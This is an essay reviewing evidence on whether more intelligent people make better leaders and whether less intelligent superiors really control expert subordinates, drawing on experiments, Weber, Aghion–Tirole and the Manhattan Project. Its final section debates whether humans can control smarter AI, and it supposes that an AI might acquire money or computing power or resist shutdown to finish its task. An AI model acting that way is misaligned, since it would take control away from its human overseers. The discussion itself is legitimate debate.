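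Earnings are also an imperfect measure of power. A company's owner controls its staff whether she takes a salary, dividends or nothing, but wage data include only the salary. This probably matters most at the very top, where capital income is largest. These studies also leave out the years after age 45, when many people get their most powerful jobs.

Occupational prestige is also a poor measure of power. Keuschnigg and colleagues write that people in the most prestigious jobs have the most economic and political power. But the top of the scale they used includes mathematicians and life scientists as well as heads of government, and few mathematicians have much authority over other people.

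Company size and political office are more direct measures of power. In Sweden, average intelligence scores keep rising with both, up to the heads of the largest companies and members of parliament. Intelligence might still stop mattering above that level, among prime ministers or the owners of the greatest fortunes.

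## Whether more intelligent leaders would do better

People who choose leaders often pass over the most intelligent candidate, and the four explanations differ on whether this does harm. If extra intelligence does little to improve leadership, a board makes no mistake by choosing an energetic manager over a cleverer but listless one. If it helps a lot, the board's poor judgement or private motives harm staff and shareholders. The coalition view is compatible with either answer, since intelligence might do little to keep leaders in power but still affect how well they use it.

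Leaders' average intelligence scores can't show whether more intelligent leaders would do better, because they reflect only who gets chosen. Comparing successful leaders with unsuccessful ones is also misleading, partly because able managers may get better staff. A better test is to assign people to the job at random.

### Managers chosen by lot

In *How do you identify a good manager?* (2026), Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues ran such an experiment with 555 people at the University of Essex, about two-thirds of them graduate students. Everyone first took several tests. One used visual patterns to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Another measured economic decision-making, the ability to put limited resources to their best use.

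A third of the participants then became managers, and each led four teams in turn, usually with two new workers each time. The teams had eight minutes to solve numerical, spatial and analytical problems. A team's score was its lowest score on any of the three, so a team with 20 points for numerical problems, 15 for spatial and 4 for analytical scored 4. The manager decided who worked on what and also solved problems. Only the manager could see the team's score, but it didn't show which kind of problem had the lowest score, so a good manager kept asking the workers.

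Even the opening assignment could be tricky. The numbers in this invented example are the points each person would earn on each kind of problem.

| | Numerical | Spatial | Analytical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| Worker A | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Worker B | 8 | 5 | 3 |

If the manager takes the numerical problems, which she is best at, the team can score at most 5, because one of the workers has to do the spatial ones. If she takes the spatial problems and gives the analytical ones to A and the numerical ones to B, the team scores 7. In the experiment, teams whose managers always found the best opening assignment scored half a standard deviation higher than teams whose managers never did.

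A high score might be due to good workers, or to a manager who is good at puzzles. Weidmann and colleagues therefore tested how well each person solved the three kinds of problem alone, and used the results to predict each team's score. Measured in SDs from the average, the prediction was

0.21 × (manager's solo skill) + 0.27 × (workers' solo skill)

If the manager is one SD above average and the workers are half an SD above, the team should score about 0.35. If it scores 0.60 instead, the extra 0.25 could be luck, or two workers who happened to get on well. But if the same manager's teams keep beating their predictions with different workers, the manager is the likely reason. The manager's contribution is the average surplus over the four rounds.

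A manager who was one SD better than average by this measure raised the team's score by 0.22 SD. Including the manager's own puzzle-solving, the gain was 0.28 SD, about the same as the gain from having workers who were one SD more skilled.

### What made a good manager

Weidmann and colleagues gave similar tests to store managers at a South American grocery chain. The table shows how well each trait predicted performance in the two studies. The figures for the experiment are correlations, while those for the stores are the change in performance, in standard deviations (SDs), associated with a one-SD increase in the trait.

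| Trait | Managers chosen by lot (90) | Managers who wanted the job (96) | Store managers (94) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | 0.22 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Economic decision-making | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Reading emotions from photographs of eyes | −0.02 | 0.19 | −0.15 |
| Extraversion | −0.07 | −0.23 | – |

Among the managers chosen by lot, only two of 13 traits, fluid intelligence and economic decision-making, had a statistically significant link to performance, and both links held after adjusting for education. Weidmann and colleagues put more emphasis on decision-making, but intelligence was the more consistent predictor in the experiment, because it also predicted performance among the managers who had wanted the job.

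A correlation of 0.22 looks small, but four short rounds give only a rough idea of how good a manager is. Lasting differences between managers seem to account for only about a fifth of the variation in their measured contributions. Dividing by the square root of that fraction, as with the unreliable draft tests, gives a correlation of about 0.5 between intelligence and true managerial ability. The uncertainty is very large with so few managers. But if the estimate is right, a manager who is one SD more intelligent adds

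0.5 × 0.22 ≈ 0.11 SD

to the team's score. So intelligence may be one of the main differences between good and bad managers and still have only a small effect on any one result. If two otherwise equal teams competed, the one with the more intelligent manager would win about 53% of the time.

In the earlier example, groups of four followed whoever ranked highest on a quality that correlated with intelligence at 0.2, and their leaders averaged about 12 IQ points lower than the groups' most intelligent members. By the experiment's figures, that gap would lower a group's performance by roughly 0.1 SD. Few groups would notice such a loss in a single task, though a company with hundreds of teams might care about it a lot.

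Even this may overstate the value of intelligence, because the teams' work was so much like an intelligence test. The solo tests took four minutes each and can't have measured puzzle-solving perfectly, so some of the more intelligent managers may have contributed extra right answers rather than better management.

### Managers who wanted the job

Before managers were chosen, the participants rated how much they wanted the role from 1 to 10. In about half of the 39 sessions, the people who wanted the role most got it, and in the others managers were chosen by lottery. Teams whose managers were chosen for wanting the role scored 0.13 standard deviations lower than teams whose managers were chosen by lottery, or about 0.10 lower after adjusting for the teams' abilities and other differences.

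The published abstract states without qualification that people who choose to manage perform worse. The evidence for this is fairly weak, since a gap of 0.13 SD or more in either direction would appear about 9% of the time if there were no real difference. The evidence that the volunteers were not better is much stronger, so an employer who considers only volunteers probably gains little from their enthusiasm.

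The people keenest to lead tended to be outgoing, willing to take risks and male, and they overrated their own performance. More intelligent people were no less keen than others, so there was no sign in this group of the reluctance that might keep able people out of leadership. However, the job lasted only about an hour and paid the same on average as being a worker, so nobody had to give up a career for it.

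These results favour the view that contests for leadership reward the wrong traits. Outgoing people are more likely to become leaders, but extraversion had no clear relationship with performance among the managers chosen by lot, and the more outgoing volunteers did worse.

Talking more does not seem to make someone a better leader. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) assigned each of 249 leaders to six teams of human followers, as a benchmark for a test that used AI followers. Each team member had some of the clues to a puzzle, and the leader had to collect them and decide on an answer. Leaders who said more got no better results. Successful leaders asked more questions, and people in their teams took turns speaking more often.

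More intelligent leaders did better in this experiment too, but more educated ones did not. Skill at reading emotions correlated with success at 0.45, although it had made no difference among the managers chosen by lot. Perhaps this skill helps more when a leader has to draw information out of people than when the main task is to divide up the work.

### Intelligence in the grocery stores

The store managers' jobs were much less like a reasoning test. Weidmann and colleagues recruited 225 of them and linked their test scores to 28 months of sales. The managers worked in Colombia, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Good managers can be as important as the entire team*. Headquarters regularly moved managers between stores, so the researchers could estimate how good each manager was from how sales changed after these moves.

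A manager one standard deviation above average raised a store's sales by 25%, or $4.1 million a year. That estimate is probably too high, because the researchers used the same sales records to identify good managers and to measure their effect, so some of the "good" managers may just have been lucky. Headquarters also didn't assign managers at random, but sales trends before the moves don't suggest that it was sending good managers to stores that were already improving.

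More intelligent store managers did no better than the others. This is the most awkward result for the view that companies should choose cleverer managers. It isn't conclusive, because the intelligence test was shortened and only 94 managers had complete data. The study could have missed a real benefit of up to about 0.15 SD, and restriction of range may also have hidden part of any benefit.

Economic decision-making skill did predict sales. A score one standard deviation higher went with about 5% more sales, and the link became slightly stronger after adjusting for fluid intelligence and the ability to read emotions. Managers with higher scores also ran out of stock less often. The test involves a lot of numbers, so it probably overlaps with what intelligence tests measure, but the skill that helped in the stores was evidently different from the one that helps people complete visual patterns.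 It may be closer to Sternberg's practical intelligence.

Employers seem to reward fluid intelligence. Weidmann and colleagues found the LinkedIn career histories of 73 people who had been managers in the Essex experiment. They averaged one promotion every four years, and those who scored one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence received about 50% more promotions. Managers who had done well in the experiment were also promoted faster. The sample is small and most of the managers had only just started their careers, but the results give no reason to think that employers penalize intelligence.

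### Promoting the best salesperson

Many firms fill management jobs by promoting whoever is best at the job below. In a satirical 1969 book, Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull argued that in a hierarchy "every employee tends to rise to his level of incompetence". People who do a job well get promoted until they reach one they do badly, and then stay there. This idea is called the Peter Principle, though economists now usually use the term more narrowly to mean that firms promote people who excel in their current jobs over those who would make the best managers.

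Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, tested this with the sales records of 38,843 workers at 131 American firms, 1,553 of whom became managers. A salesperson who sold twice as much as an otherwise similar colleague was 32% more likely to be promoted in a given month. Benson and colleagues judged the new managers by how workers' sales changed when they got a different boss. If one new manager had sold twice as much as another before promotion, each subordinate sold about 6% less under the better seller.

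This doesn't prove that good salespeople make bad managers. Like the short basketball prospects, poor sellers who get promoted probably have other strengths. Benson and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at borderline promotions, where workers became managers only because their firm happened to be promoting many people that month. If firms cared only about finding good managers, these workers should all be about equally good at managing, whatever their sales. But those with weak sales records did much better as managers than those with strong ones, so the firms must have set a lower standard for their best sellers.

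Benson and colleagues estimated that subordinates' sales would have been about 30% higher if firms had promoted the team member with the best predicted performance as a manager. Choosing another team member at random would have been slightly better than the firms' actual choices. Salespeople who had shared credit for sales with more colleagues seemed to make better managers, but firms were, if anything, less likely to promote them.

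The firms may still have had good reasons to promote their top sellers. The hope of promotion makes people work harder, and a firm that passes over its top seller can lose that person. Workers who had outsold a promoted teammate were 23 percentage points less likely to remain with the firm a year later than otherwise similar teammates. Firms also gave less weight to sales when promoting people if managers had larger teams, where a bad manager does more damage, or if commissions already gave people a strong reason to sell. This fits the view that selectors have their own reasons to pass over the best leader, in this case to motivate everyone else, which could be good for the firm as a whole.

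The study had no data on intelligence or education, so it can't show whether the people who would have managed better were also more intelligent. The Peter Principle could make managers more intelligent. A software company that always promotes its best programmer will probably end up with very intelligent managers, some of whom are bad at managing. Someone can be highly intelligent and still be in the wrong job, though people who complain about an incompetent boss often assume that the boss is stupid.

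### Educated heads of government

Rulers often lose office because the economy is doing badly, which makes it hard to tell whether a change of ruler affected growth or the other way round. A ruler's natural death usually has nothing to do with the economy, so it can come close to a random change of ruler. In *Do Educated Leaders Matter?*, Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2011) collected data on more than 1,000 political leaders between 1875 and 2004, and studied what happened to growth when leaders died naturally or left office because of a terminal illness.

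Researchers concluded that more educated leaders produce higher growth. According to *Do educated leaders matter?* (2011), a blog post about the research, annual growth fell by an average of 0.71 percentage points after a country lost a leader with a postgraduate qualification, but by only 0.05 points after it lost one without. A fall of 0.71 points that lasted five years would leave the economy about 3.5% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

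Leaders who die in office leave at random times, but their education was not randomly assigned. Countries or parties that choose a leader with a doctorate may differ from others in ways that also make losing a leader more harmful to growth. So the result is better evidence that some leaders affect growth than that education is the reason.

Education might also influence how leaders govern through what they were taught, rather than through how able they are. Li, Xi and Yao (2018), in *Leaders' Education and Economic Liberalization*, studied more than 140 countries and found that educated leaders did more to liberalize their economies, and this was clearest for leaders with degrees in economics or natural science. They treat education as a source of ideas. An economics graduate who has learned the case for free trade may lower tariffs without being any more intelligent than a predecessor who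 studied law.

In 2016, by contrast, the political scientists Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu found that politicians with a university degree did no better in office than those without one. Both results could be right. Besley and his co-authors compared leaders who had postgraduate qualifications with everyone else, so their less educated group includes ordinary graduates. And where most politicians have degrees, those who reach high office without one may have other exceptional strengths, which would hide any benefit of education.

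Neither result is strong evidence about intelligence. Schooling predicts intelligence test scores only moderately well in the general population, and probably less well among leaders. Intelligence could still help even if graduates govern no better, because many able people never went to university. If leaders with doctorates do govern better, the reason might be their training, their contacts or the persistence it takes to finish a doctorate.

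### Finnish councillors and local finances

Jokela and colleagues used Finnish politicians' conscription scores to test more directly whether abler councillors improve their municipality's finances. They looked at close contests between candidates of the same party, because prosperous towns may attract abler candidates and also collect more tax, which could distort a simple comparison. Suppose that in each of two similar towns, a few votes decide which of two candidates gets a party's last seat. The candidate with the higher test score wins in one town, and the one with the lower score wins in the other. The first town then has a slightly more intelligent council largely by luck, with the same balance of parties, so a later difference in finances is more likely to be the councillors' doing.

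Municipalities whose councils gained more members with high leadership motivation had healthier finances afterwards. The estimates for intelligence were in the same direction but not statistically significant, which leaves open whether more intelligent leaders would do better. One extra able councillor can't change much in a council that decides by majority vote, so the effect of even a useful trait would be hard to detect. Sound finances are also only one part of governing well, and some voters would accept more debt for a better school.

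The result for leadership motivation seems to conflict with the Essex experiment, where people who wanted to be in charge did no better, and perhaps worse, than people chosen by lot. But the Finnish study compares only candidates who chose to stand, so it can't show how they would have done against councillors picked at random. A councillor's term also lasts years, with many long meetings, and somebody who enjoys the work may keep working hard at it after others have lost interest.

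## Whether the less intelligent superior is really in control

More intelligent councillors can improve a town's finances only if they themselves decide how to spend the money. If they approve whatever the finance director proposes, the results depend on the director's ability rather than theirs. Less intelligent superiors might then have less control over their more intelligent experts than they seem to, because the experts are in effect making the decisions.

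### The dilettante and the expert

Weber wrote in *Bureaucracy* that a political master always faces trained officials as "a dilettante facing the expert". He thought this applied to a king, a president, a parliament or the people voting in a referendum. Frederick the Great of Prussia was an absolute monarch, but his officials ignored his angry decrees to abolish serfdom, which they saw as the passing ideas of an amateur.

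Officials add to this advantage by keeping secrets. Diplomacy and war require some secrecy, but Weber thought officials go much further, because a poorly informed parliament has little power over them. He even considered an absolute monarch weaker in some ways than a constitutional one. A constitutional king can learn from public criticism what his officials are doing wrong, while an absolute monarch hears only what they tell him.

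*Bureaucracy* (Beetham, 1997) quotes Weber's conclusion that "the dictatorship of the official is on the advance". Later writers extended the idea to business. James Burnham predicted in 1941 that managers would replace capitalists as the ruling class. In 1967 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that power in large corporations had passed to the "technostructure", the engineers, planners and other specialists whose combined knowledge is needed for large decisions. If he was right, chief executives mostly approve what groups of specialists have already worked out.

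But Weber also gave reasons to doubt that experts rule. Being indispensable doesn't make people powerful, he argued, or slaves would have been powerful wherever the economy depended on them. He compared an official to a small cog that can neither start the machine nor stop it, and thought a bureaucracy would work for anyone who took control at the top. An occupying army has to replace only the highest officials. Bismarck, who had dominated the German government for decades, was surprised after his resignation to see his ministers carry on as if nothing had happened.

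People who think superiors are really in control point out that officials who will work for either side in a war are not setting the government's aims. A mayor's lawyer may rewrite every clause of a contract, but it is still the contract the mayor wanted.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) turned Weber's observation into a model that helps show when each side is right. The superior has the formal authority to decide, but real authority depends on who has the information.

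In the model, a superior and a subordinate are looking for a project to carry out. The possible projects all look alike at first, and some would be disastrous. Each person investigates and either learns what every project is worth or learns nothing. If the superior finds out, she picks her favourite, whatever the subordinate thinks. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes his own favourite, and she accepts it because choosing blindly would be worse. If neither finds out, they do nothing.

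Suppose that the superior finds out with probability 0.3 and the subordinate with probability 0.8. The chances of the three outcomes are

Superior decides on her own knowledge: 0.3

Superior adopts the subordinate's proposal: (1 − 0.3) × 0.8 = 0.56

Neither knows: (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.14

So the subordinate's choice prevails nearly twice as often as the superior's, although she could overrule him every time.

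How much a superior knows about a decision may depend on intelligence, but it also depends on time. A brilliant chief executive with a dozen divisions will usually know less about each one than the person who runs it, and so will approve most of what the division heads propose. Experts can therefore have real authority even when their superiors are more intelligent, and replacing a superior with a cleverer one won't necessarily change who decides.

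### Why a superior may prefer not to know

How much the superior loses by approving proposals she can't judge depends on how similar the two people's interests are. Let her favourite project be worth 100 to her, and let the subordinate's favourite be worth 100 × *α* to her on average. If she finds out with probability *E* and he does with probability *e*, she can expect

100 × [*E* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α*]

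With the probabilities above and *α* = 0.8, this comes to about 75.

She may do better by investigating less. The subordinate gets his favourite project only when she doesn't know enough to overrule him, so the more she investigates, the less reason he has to make an effort. If she cuts her chance of finding out from 0.3 to 0.1, anything he learns will be decisive 90% of the time instead of 70%. Suppose he responds by working harder and raises his chance from 0.8 to 0.95. She can then expect about 78, and she has also saved time.

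This works only if he believes she will stay out of it. Once he has done the extra work, she could raise her expected gain to about 83 by investigating after all. He can foresee this, so her promise not to interfere may not persuade him. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a superior can make such a promise believable by taking on too much work. In their model, the best number of subordinates is always so large that the last one costs more than he directly brings in. He is still worth having because he keeps the superior too busy to interfere with the others.

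Staying uninformed is a bad idea when interests diverge. If *α* is 0.5 instead of 0.8, the same change lowers the superior's expected payoff from 58 to about 53. Leaving aside the time she saves, she gains from knowing less with these numbers only if the subordinate's favourite is worth at least 68% as much to her as her own.

Diverging interests also make subordinates less willing to share what they know. Suppose the subordinate could give the superior background that would make her own investigation easier. If her investigation succeeds, she picks the project, and if it fails, he has a 0.8 chance of getting his favourite. He therefore helps her only if her favourite would give him, on average, more than 80% of the benefit of his own. This is the official secrecy Weber described, but the subordinate's motive is to get the project he prefers rather than a love of power. If interests diverge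 so far that the subordinate's favourite would usually harm her, she should reject any proposal she can't check, and his knowledge gives him no authority.

A superior can avoid some of these problems by letting the subordinate decide. The subordinate then has more reason to investigate and less reason to hide information. But in the 24% of cases in the example where both people know the answer, his preferred option would now be chosen instead of hers. Aghion and Tirole expect superiors to delegate decisions that matter little to themselves and a lot to the subordinate. This fits the view that superiors keep control of what they care about most, even if experts make most of the decisions.

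A superior's real authority is hard to measure. Counting how often superiors overrule their experts is misleading, because experts avoid proposing what they expect a superior to reject. A minister who has never turned down a proposal may not understand any of them, or her officials may know what she would turn down and not propose it.

### Controlling people who know more

A superior who can't follow an expert's reasoning can still judge the results. A patient can notice that a knee works again without understanding surgery. Aghion and Tirole cite an account of General Electric in the 1980s, when head office largely left its long-established businesses alone and controlled their managers through budgets and bonuses. Head office was much more involved in newer fields such as aircraft engines and medical equipment, where uncertainty made it harder to reward managers by results.

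Judging by results works badly when failures are rare or come late. Suppose an engineer builds dykes that would fail in a flood that has a 1% chance of happening each year. A mayor who serves for ten years has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of leaving office without learning that the dykes were bad.

Rival experts can expose a mistake before it does any damage. Weber thought that monarchs set up councils of experts partly so that the experts would keep one another in check. Suppose two advisers answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 80% of the time. They will agree 68% of the time, and when they do, they will be right 94% of the time. A superior who knows nothing about the subject can therefore trust an answer they agree on more than one from either adviser alone. If they disagree, she learns only that the answer is uncertain.

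Agreement between advisers is much less reassuring when they trained together or would both profit from the same answer. Good rivals may also be hard to find. Weber thought that private companies usually know their own business better than any government official does, because their mistakes cost them money. In his account, rulers gave up councils because consulting them took time and rulers came to need quick decisions. Urgency also favours the expert in Aghion and Tirole's model. They suggest that a subordinate might submit a doubtful project late to leave less time for checking, though the delay could itself arouse suspicion.

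Controlling the budget requires less knowledge. A minister can end a laboratory's project by refusing to pay for it, however brilliant the physicists are. But often only the experts know what the work should cost, so she can't tell a padded request from an honest one, and she may cut the most useful part without knowing it. Sometimes superiors don't see the figures. Minutes published by the National Security Archive record that a committee overseeing the American atomic bomb project in the Second World War agreed not to report the estimated cost to higher authority for the time being, because the plans were so uncertain.

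Superiors can also dismiss experts. Weber observed that a monarch can easily replace an inconvenient official because others are always waiting for promotion, and that only officials with private wealth can afford to risk their jobs. This explains how officials can be indispensable as a group while each one obeys. They could resist together, but only if each expected the others to join. Dismissal is a weak threat against the only engineer who understands the power grid. The power to dismiss also doesn't help the superior judge which expert deserves it, and a successor from the same profession may give the same advice.

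### Auditors in Punjab and councillors in Uganda

An auditor can check that an official obtained three quotes for a microscope without knowing anything about microscopes. But auditors have interests of their own. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this matters in Punjab, Pakistan, where each government office has a procurement officer who buys supplies such as paper and cleaning products. An outside auditor has to approve the paperwork before the supplier gets paid, and can delay the payment by asking for more documents. Officers reported that incomplete documents would damage their careers more than overpaying would, although the government's stated aim was value for money.

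Bandiera and colleagues randomly divided about 600 officers into four groups. One group got more autonomy, through a cash balance of about $1,000 to spend without prior approval and an official list limiting which documents the auditor could demand. Another could win bonuses of up to two months' salary for good value. A third group got both, and the fourth carried on as before. The researchers compared the prices the groups paid for 25 simple goods, adjusting for details such as the exact type of paper.

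Autonomy lowered prices by about 9% without reducing quality. The bonuses alone lowered them by about 3%, which could have been chance. The effects depended on the auditor. Bandiera and colleagues treated auditors as obstructive if they left many approvals until the last month of the financial year, when offices are about to lose any unspent money. Autonomy cut prices by up to 20% under the most obstructive auditors and made no difference under the least obstructive. Bonuses worked only where auditors were reasonably prompt, presumably because an officer can't get a good price from a supplier who expects to wait months for the money. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the average effect.

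They explain the results with a model in which officers and auditors can each be good (acting in the public interest) or bad (corrupt or lazy). The table shows their example prices, where 100 is the lowest a supplier would accept.

| | No prior approval | Good auditor | Bad auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good officer | 100 | 100 | 135 |
| Bad officer | 123 | 113 | 138 |

If half the officers and half the auditors are bad, the average price is 121.5 with auditors and 111.5 without them. When half the officers are bad, auditing lowers the average price only if fewer than one in six auditors is bad. So auditors have to be considerably more honest than the people they check.

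The officers in the experiment still faced an audit after the end of the year, so the results don't show that officials need no checking. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the research, suggests that rigorous checks after the purchase may work better than approval beforehand. Buying paper takes little expertise, though, and a superior might find it harder to catch a dishonest engineer afterwards.

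A second experiment, described in *Does Political Oversight of the Bureaucracy Increase Accountability?* (Raffler 2022), strengthened oversight instead of weakening it. Local politicians in Uganda are supposed to supervise officials but often lack the information to do it. Working with the Ugandan government in 260 local governments, Raffler gave politicians training and financial information. The politicians monitored officials more and public services improved, but only where the local leadership was not aligned with the ruling party. Where the ruling party was in control, politicians were afraid to uncover misuse of funds.

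Both reforms helped, even though one reduced oversight and the other increased it. The Punjab reform took power from auditors who could cause delays without facing consequences, and the Ugandan reform gave information to politicians, some of whom had a reason to use it. Neither study measured intelligence, but the Ugandan politicians gained control over officials after receiving a training course and a set of accounts, which presumably didn't make them more intelligent. They had lacked information and, in the ruling party's areas, also the will to use it.

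### General Groves and the physicists

In 1942 General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, took charge of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Several physicists who worked under him had Nobel Prizes. Nobody has comparable test scores for these men, but it is hard to believe that Groves was more intelligent than Enrico Fermi, and he certainly knew less physics.

In an interview kept by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves recalled that James Conant, a chemist who helped to oversee the project, had warned him about the physicist Leo Szilard. According to Conant, Szilard wanted the scientists to run the project and resented having superiors who were not nuclear physicists.

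Groves depended on the physicists to design the bomb, but he controlled the money, the sites and the flow of information. He kept secrets from his experts by telling each group only what it needed for its own work, the reverse of Weber's case, in which officials kept secrets from their master. In July 1945 he wrote to Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, to ask about Szilard. Lindemann replied that Szilard had complained about this separation of the work, but that Szilard's own security was "good to the point of brusqueness" (Groves and Lindemann, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence*).

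The clearest test of the scientists' power came in June 1945. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. The seven scientists on the committee, including Szilard, proposed demonstrating the bomb first on a desert or a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. They thought a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control and start an arms race. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

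Being right about this gave them no influence over the decision. On 1 June, the Interim Committee, a mostly civilian group that advised on the bomb, had already recommended using it without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory where the scientists worked, passed on their report with a critical covering note. It is uncertain whether Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, ever saw the report. Project officials later censored the surviving copies with ink and altered the text, including changing its description of the bomb from a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb to a thousand times.

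The experts disagreed with one another, so the politicians did not simply overrule them. The government had appointed a scientific panel of Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Fermi, three of whom had Nobel Prizes. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". On 21 June the Interim Committee agreed, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. Rival experts are supposed to help a superior find the truth, but here they also let the government follow the advice that suited its existing plan.

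Neither group of scientists claimed a right to decide, which supports the view that superiors set the aims. Franck and colleagues did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on national policy, and the panel claimed no special competence in political or military problems. But the panel's judgement that no demonstration would work was partly technical, and it removed the main alternative. Experts who leave a choice to someone else can still have a great deal of real authority over it, because they describe the options.

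President Truman had the formal authority to decide whether to use the atomic bomb, but Groves described his role as "one of noninterference", according to the historian Alex Wellerstein. In *What You May Not Know About Truman*, Wellerstein argues that the president didn't understand the plans he was leaving alone. Truman's one real intervention before the attack was to support Stimson, who wanted to keep the ancient city of Kyoto off the target list. The review *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* explains that Stimson exaggerated the contrast between Kyoto and Hiroshima. Truman probably came away believing that Hiroshima was a military base, and learned otherwise only two days after the bombing. He seems to have had no warning of the attack on Nagasaki.

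The evidence for this interpretation of Truman's thinking can't be conclusive. But if Wellerstein is right, Truman closely resembled the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, who approves a proposal because she can't judge it. The table shows who controlled what under this interpretation.

| Matter | Who had the right to decide | Who mostly decided in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and design of the bomb | Groves | The physicists |
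| Money, sites and access to information | Groves and the officials above him | Groves |
| Using the bomb without warning | Truman | The officials and officers who had planned it |
| Sparing Kyoto | Truman | Stimson |
| Bombing Nagasaki | Truman | The military |
| Stopping after Nagasaki | Truman | Truman |

The people with real authority over the bomb's use were mostly soldiers and officials who knew the plans, rather than physicists. Nobody would claim that these soldiers and officials were the most intelligent people on the project. So the case gives some support to Weber's claim that the man at the top is a dilettante, but very little to the idea that the cleverest experts rule.

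Truman's formal authority gave him real control as soon as he knew what was happening. The day after Nagasaki, he ordered the atomic bombing to stop and reserved for himself any decision to use the bomb again. Enforcing his authority was harder during the Korean War, when he decided to dismiss General Douglas MacArthur, whose popularity made this politically risky. According to Ross's account of the book, Truman also transferred a small number of atomic weapons to military custody as part of an unspoken bargain for the military's support.

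## Whether the human case extends to machines more intelligent than people

Many bosses give orders to people more intelligent than themselves. In the public debate about artificial intelligence, some computer scientists take this as a sign that people could stay in charge of machines more intelligent than they are. Others reply that the gap between a boss and a clever employee is too small to support any conclusion about such machines.

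### The mother and her baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told a conference in August 2025 that a baby controlling its mother was the only model he knew of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. According to Fortune (2025), he expects any AI system that acts on its own to try to stay alive, and he wants developers to make such systems care for people as a mother cares for her child. He has repeated the idea since, including on Canadian radio in February 2026. According to TechCentral.ie, he prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because people can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother".

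The claim that there is only one such case is wrong if taken literally. In Sweden, a randomly chosen engineer usually has a higher IQ score than a randomly chosen head of a small company. The engineer scores at least 30 points higher in about one pair in ten, though test errors make large gaps look somewhat more common than they are.

Hinton usually has a bigger gap in mind. In an interview quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, he asked the journalist Alex Kantrowitz how many cases he knew of in which a much less smart thing controls "a much smarter thing". Kantrowitz answered "Zero". That answer is wrong if "much" means 30 IQ points, but managers in charge of smarter engineers are not counterexamples if it means something like the gap between an adult and a baby.

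The baby isn't a very good example of control, though. It can get its mother out of bed at night, but it can't give her instructions, check her work or replace her, and she makes nearly every decision about its life. It does well because she cares about it. Hinton's proposal is therefore mostly about how people could be safe without being in control.

### Staff who don't want the boss's job

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for research on deep learning (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*), but he has disagreed with Hinton about this danger for years. In a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, he argued that intelligence helps a creature reach its goals but does not supply them. According to Turing Post's *Tony Zador and Yann LeCun on possibility of AI enslaving the world*, people want to dominate because of how they evolved, and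 AI systems have no such history.

In a 2023 social media post described in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, LeCun wrote that the smartest people don't dominate the rest and that the wish to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence". He expects AI systems to surpass people in every domain and still work for them, like a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member". In another post, quoted by Futurism, he noted that political, business and military leaders often have smarter advisers, and asked why leading smarter machines should feel threatening. He also told the Financial Times that if the smartest people wanted to dominate others, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful.

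The Nordic scores support LeCun's basic point that staff often outscore their leaders. In the Essex experiment, more intelligent people were no less keen to manage than others, which is consistent with his view that ambition has little to do with intelligence. Einstein's example is weaker evidence, because there are too few positions of power for most very intelligent people to hold one.

The main objection to LeCun is that people often seek power without wanting to dominate anyone. For example, a manufacturer may buy a supplier because its parts keep arriving late. A machine with a difficult task might likewise acquire money or computing power, or resist being switched off, because doing so would help it finish. Hinton similarly argues that a competent AI system will reach conclusions that nobody programmed into it. LeCun answers that people will decide what AI systems want. Whether developers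 can do that reliably depends on how machines learn, which conscripts' test scores don't measure.

LeCun's example also leaves open why the brilliant adviser doesn't take over. She may be content with her job. Or she may think she could run the country better, but need her salary and expect the police, the courts and her colleagues to side with the minister. Insecure rulers who choose dull advisers evidently don't rely on contentment to keep brilliant ones in place. If the adviser doesn't take over because she is content, a machine that was equally content might be equally safe. But if she holds back because she depends on other people, the example is reassuring only about machines that depend on people in the same way.

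### Chief executives and long-range plans

Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that AI systems would make better engineers than chief executives. They based this partly on Swedish leaders' modest test scores, which are weak evidence of how useful intelligence is to a leader. But they also gave a reason, independent of test scores, to expect extra intelligence to help leaders only a little.

Their reason is that the distant future is hard to predict, however intelligent the forecaster. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow until a forecast is no better than a rough average. If errors double every day, a forecaster whose initial information is a thousand times more accurate can predict only about ten days further ahead, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another ten days. If companies and countries are chaotic in the same way, a chief executive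 with superhuman intelligence would have little advantage in planning for the next decade.

Barak and Edelman think persuasion has similar limits, and point out that an adult's greater intelligence helps little in getting a toy away from a child. They also think we should compare a company run by a person who has AI engineers and advisers to one run entirely by AI, rather than imagine the usual contest between people and machines. The human chief executive would need only to match the AI one at setting strategy, because both would have excellent engineers.

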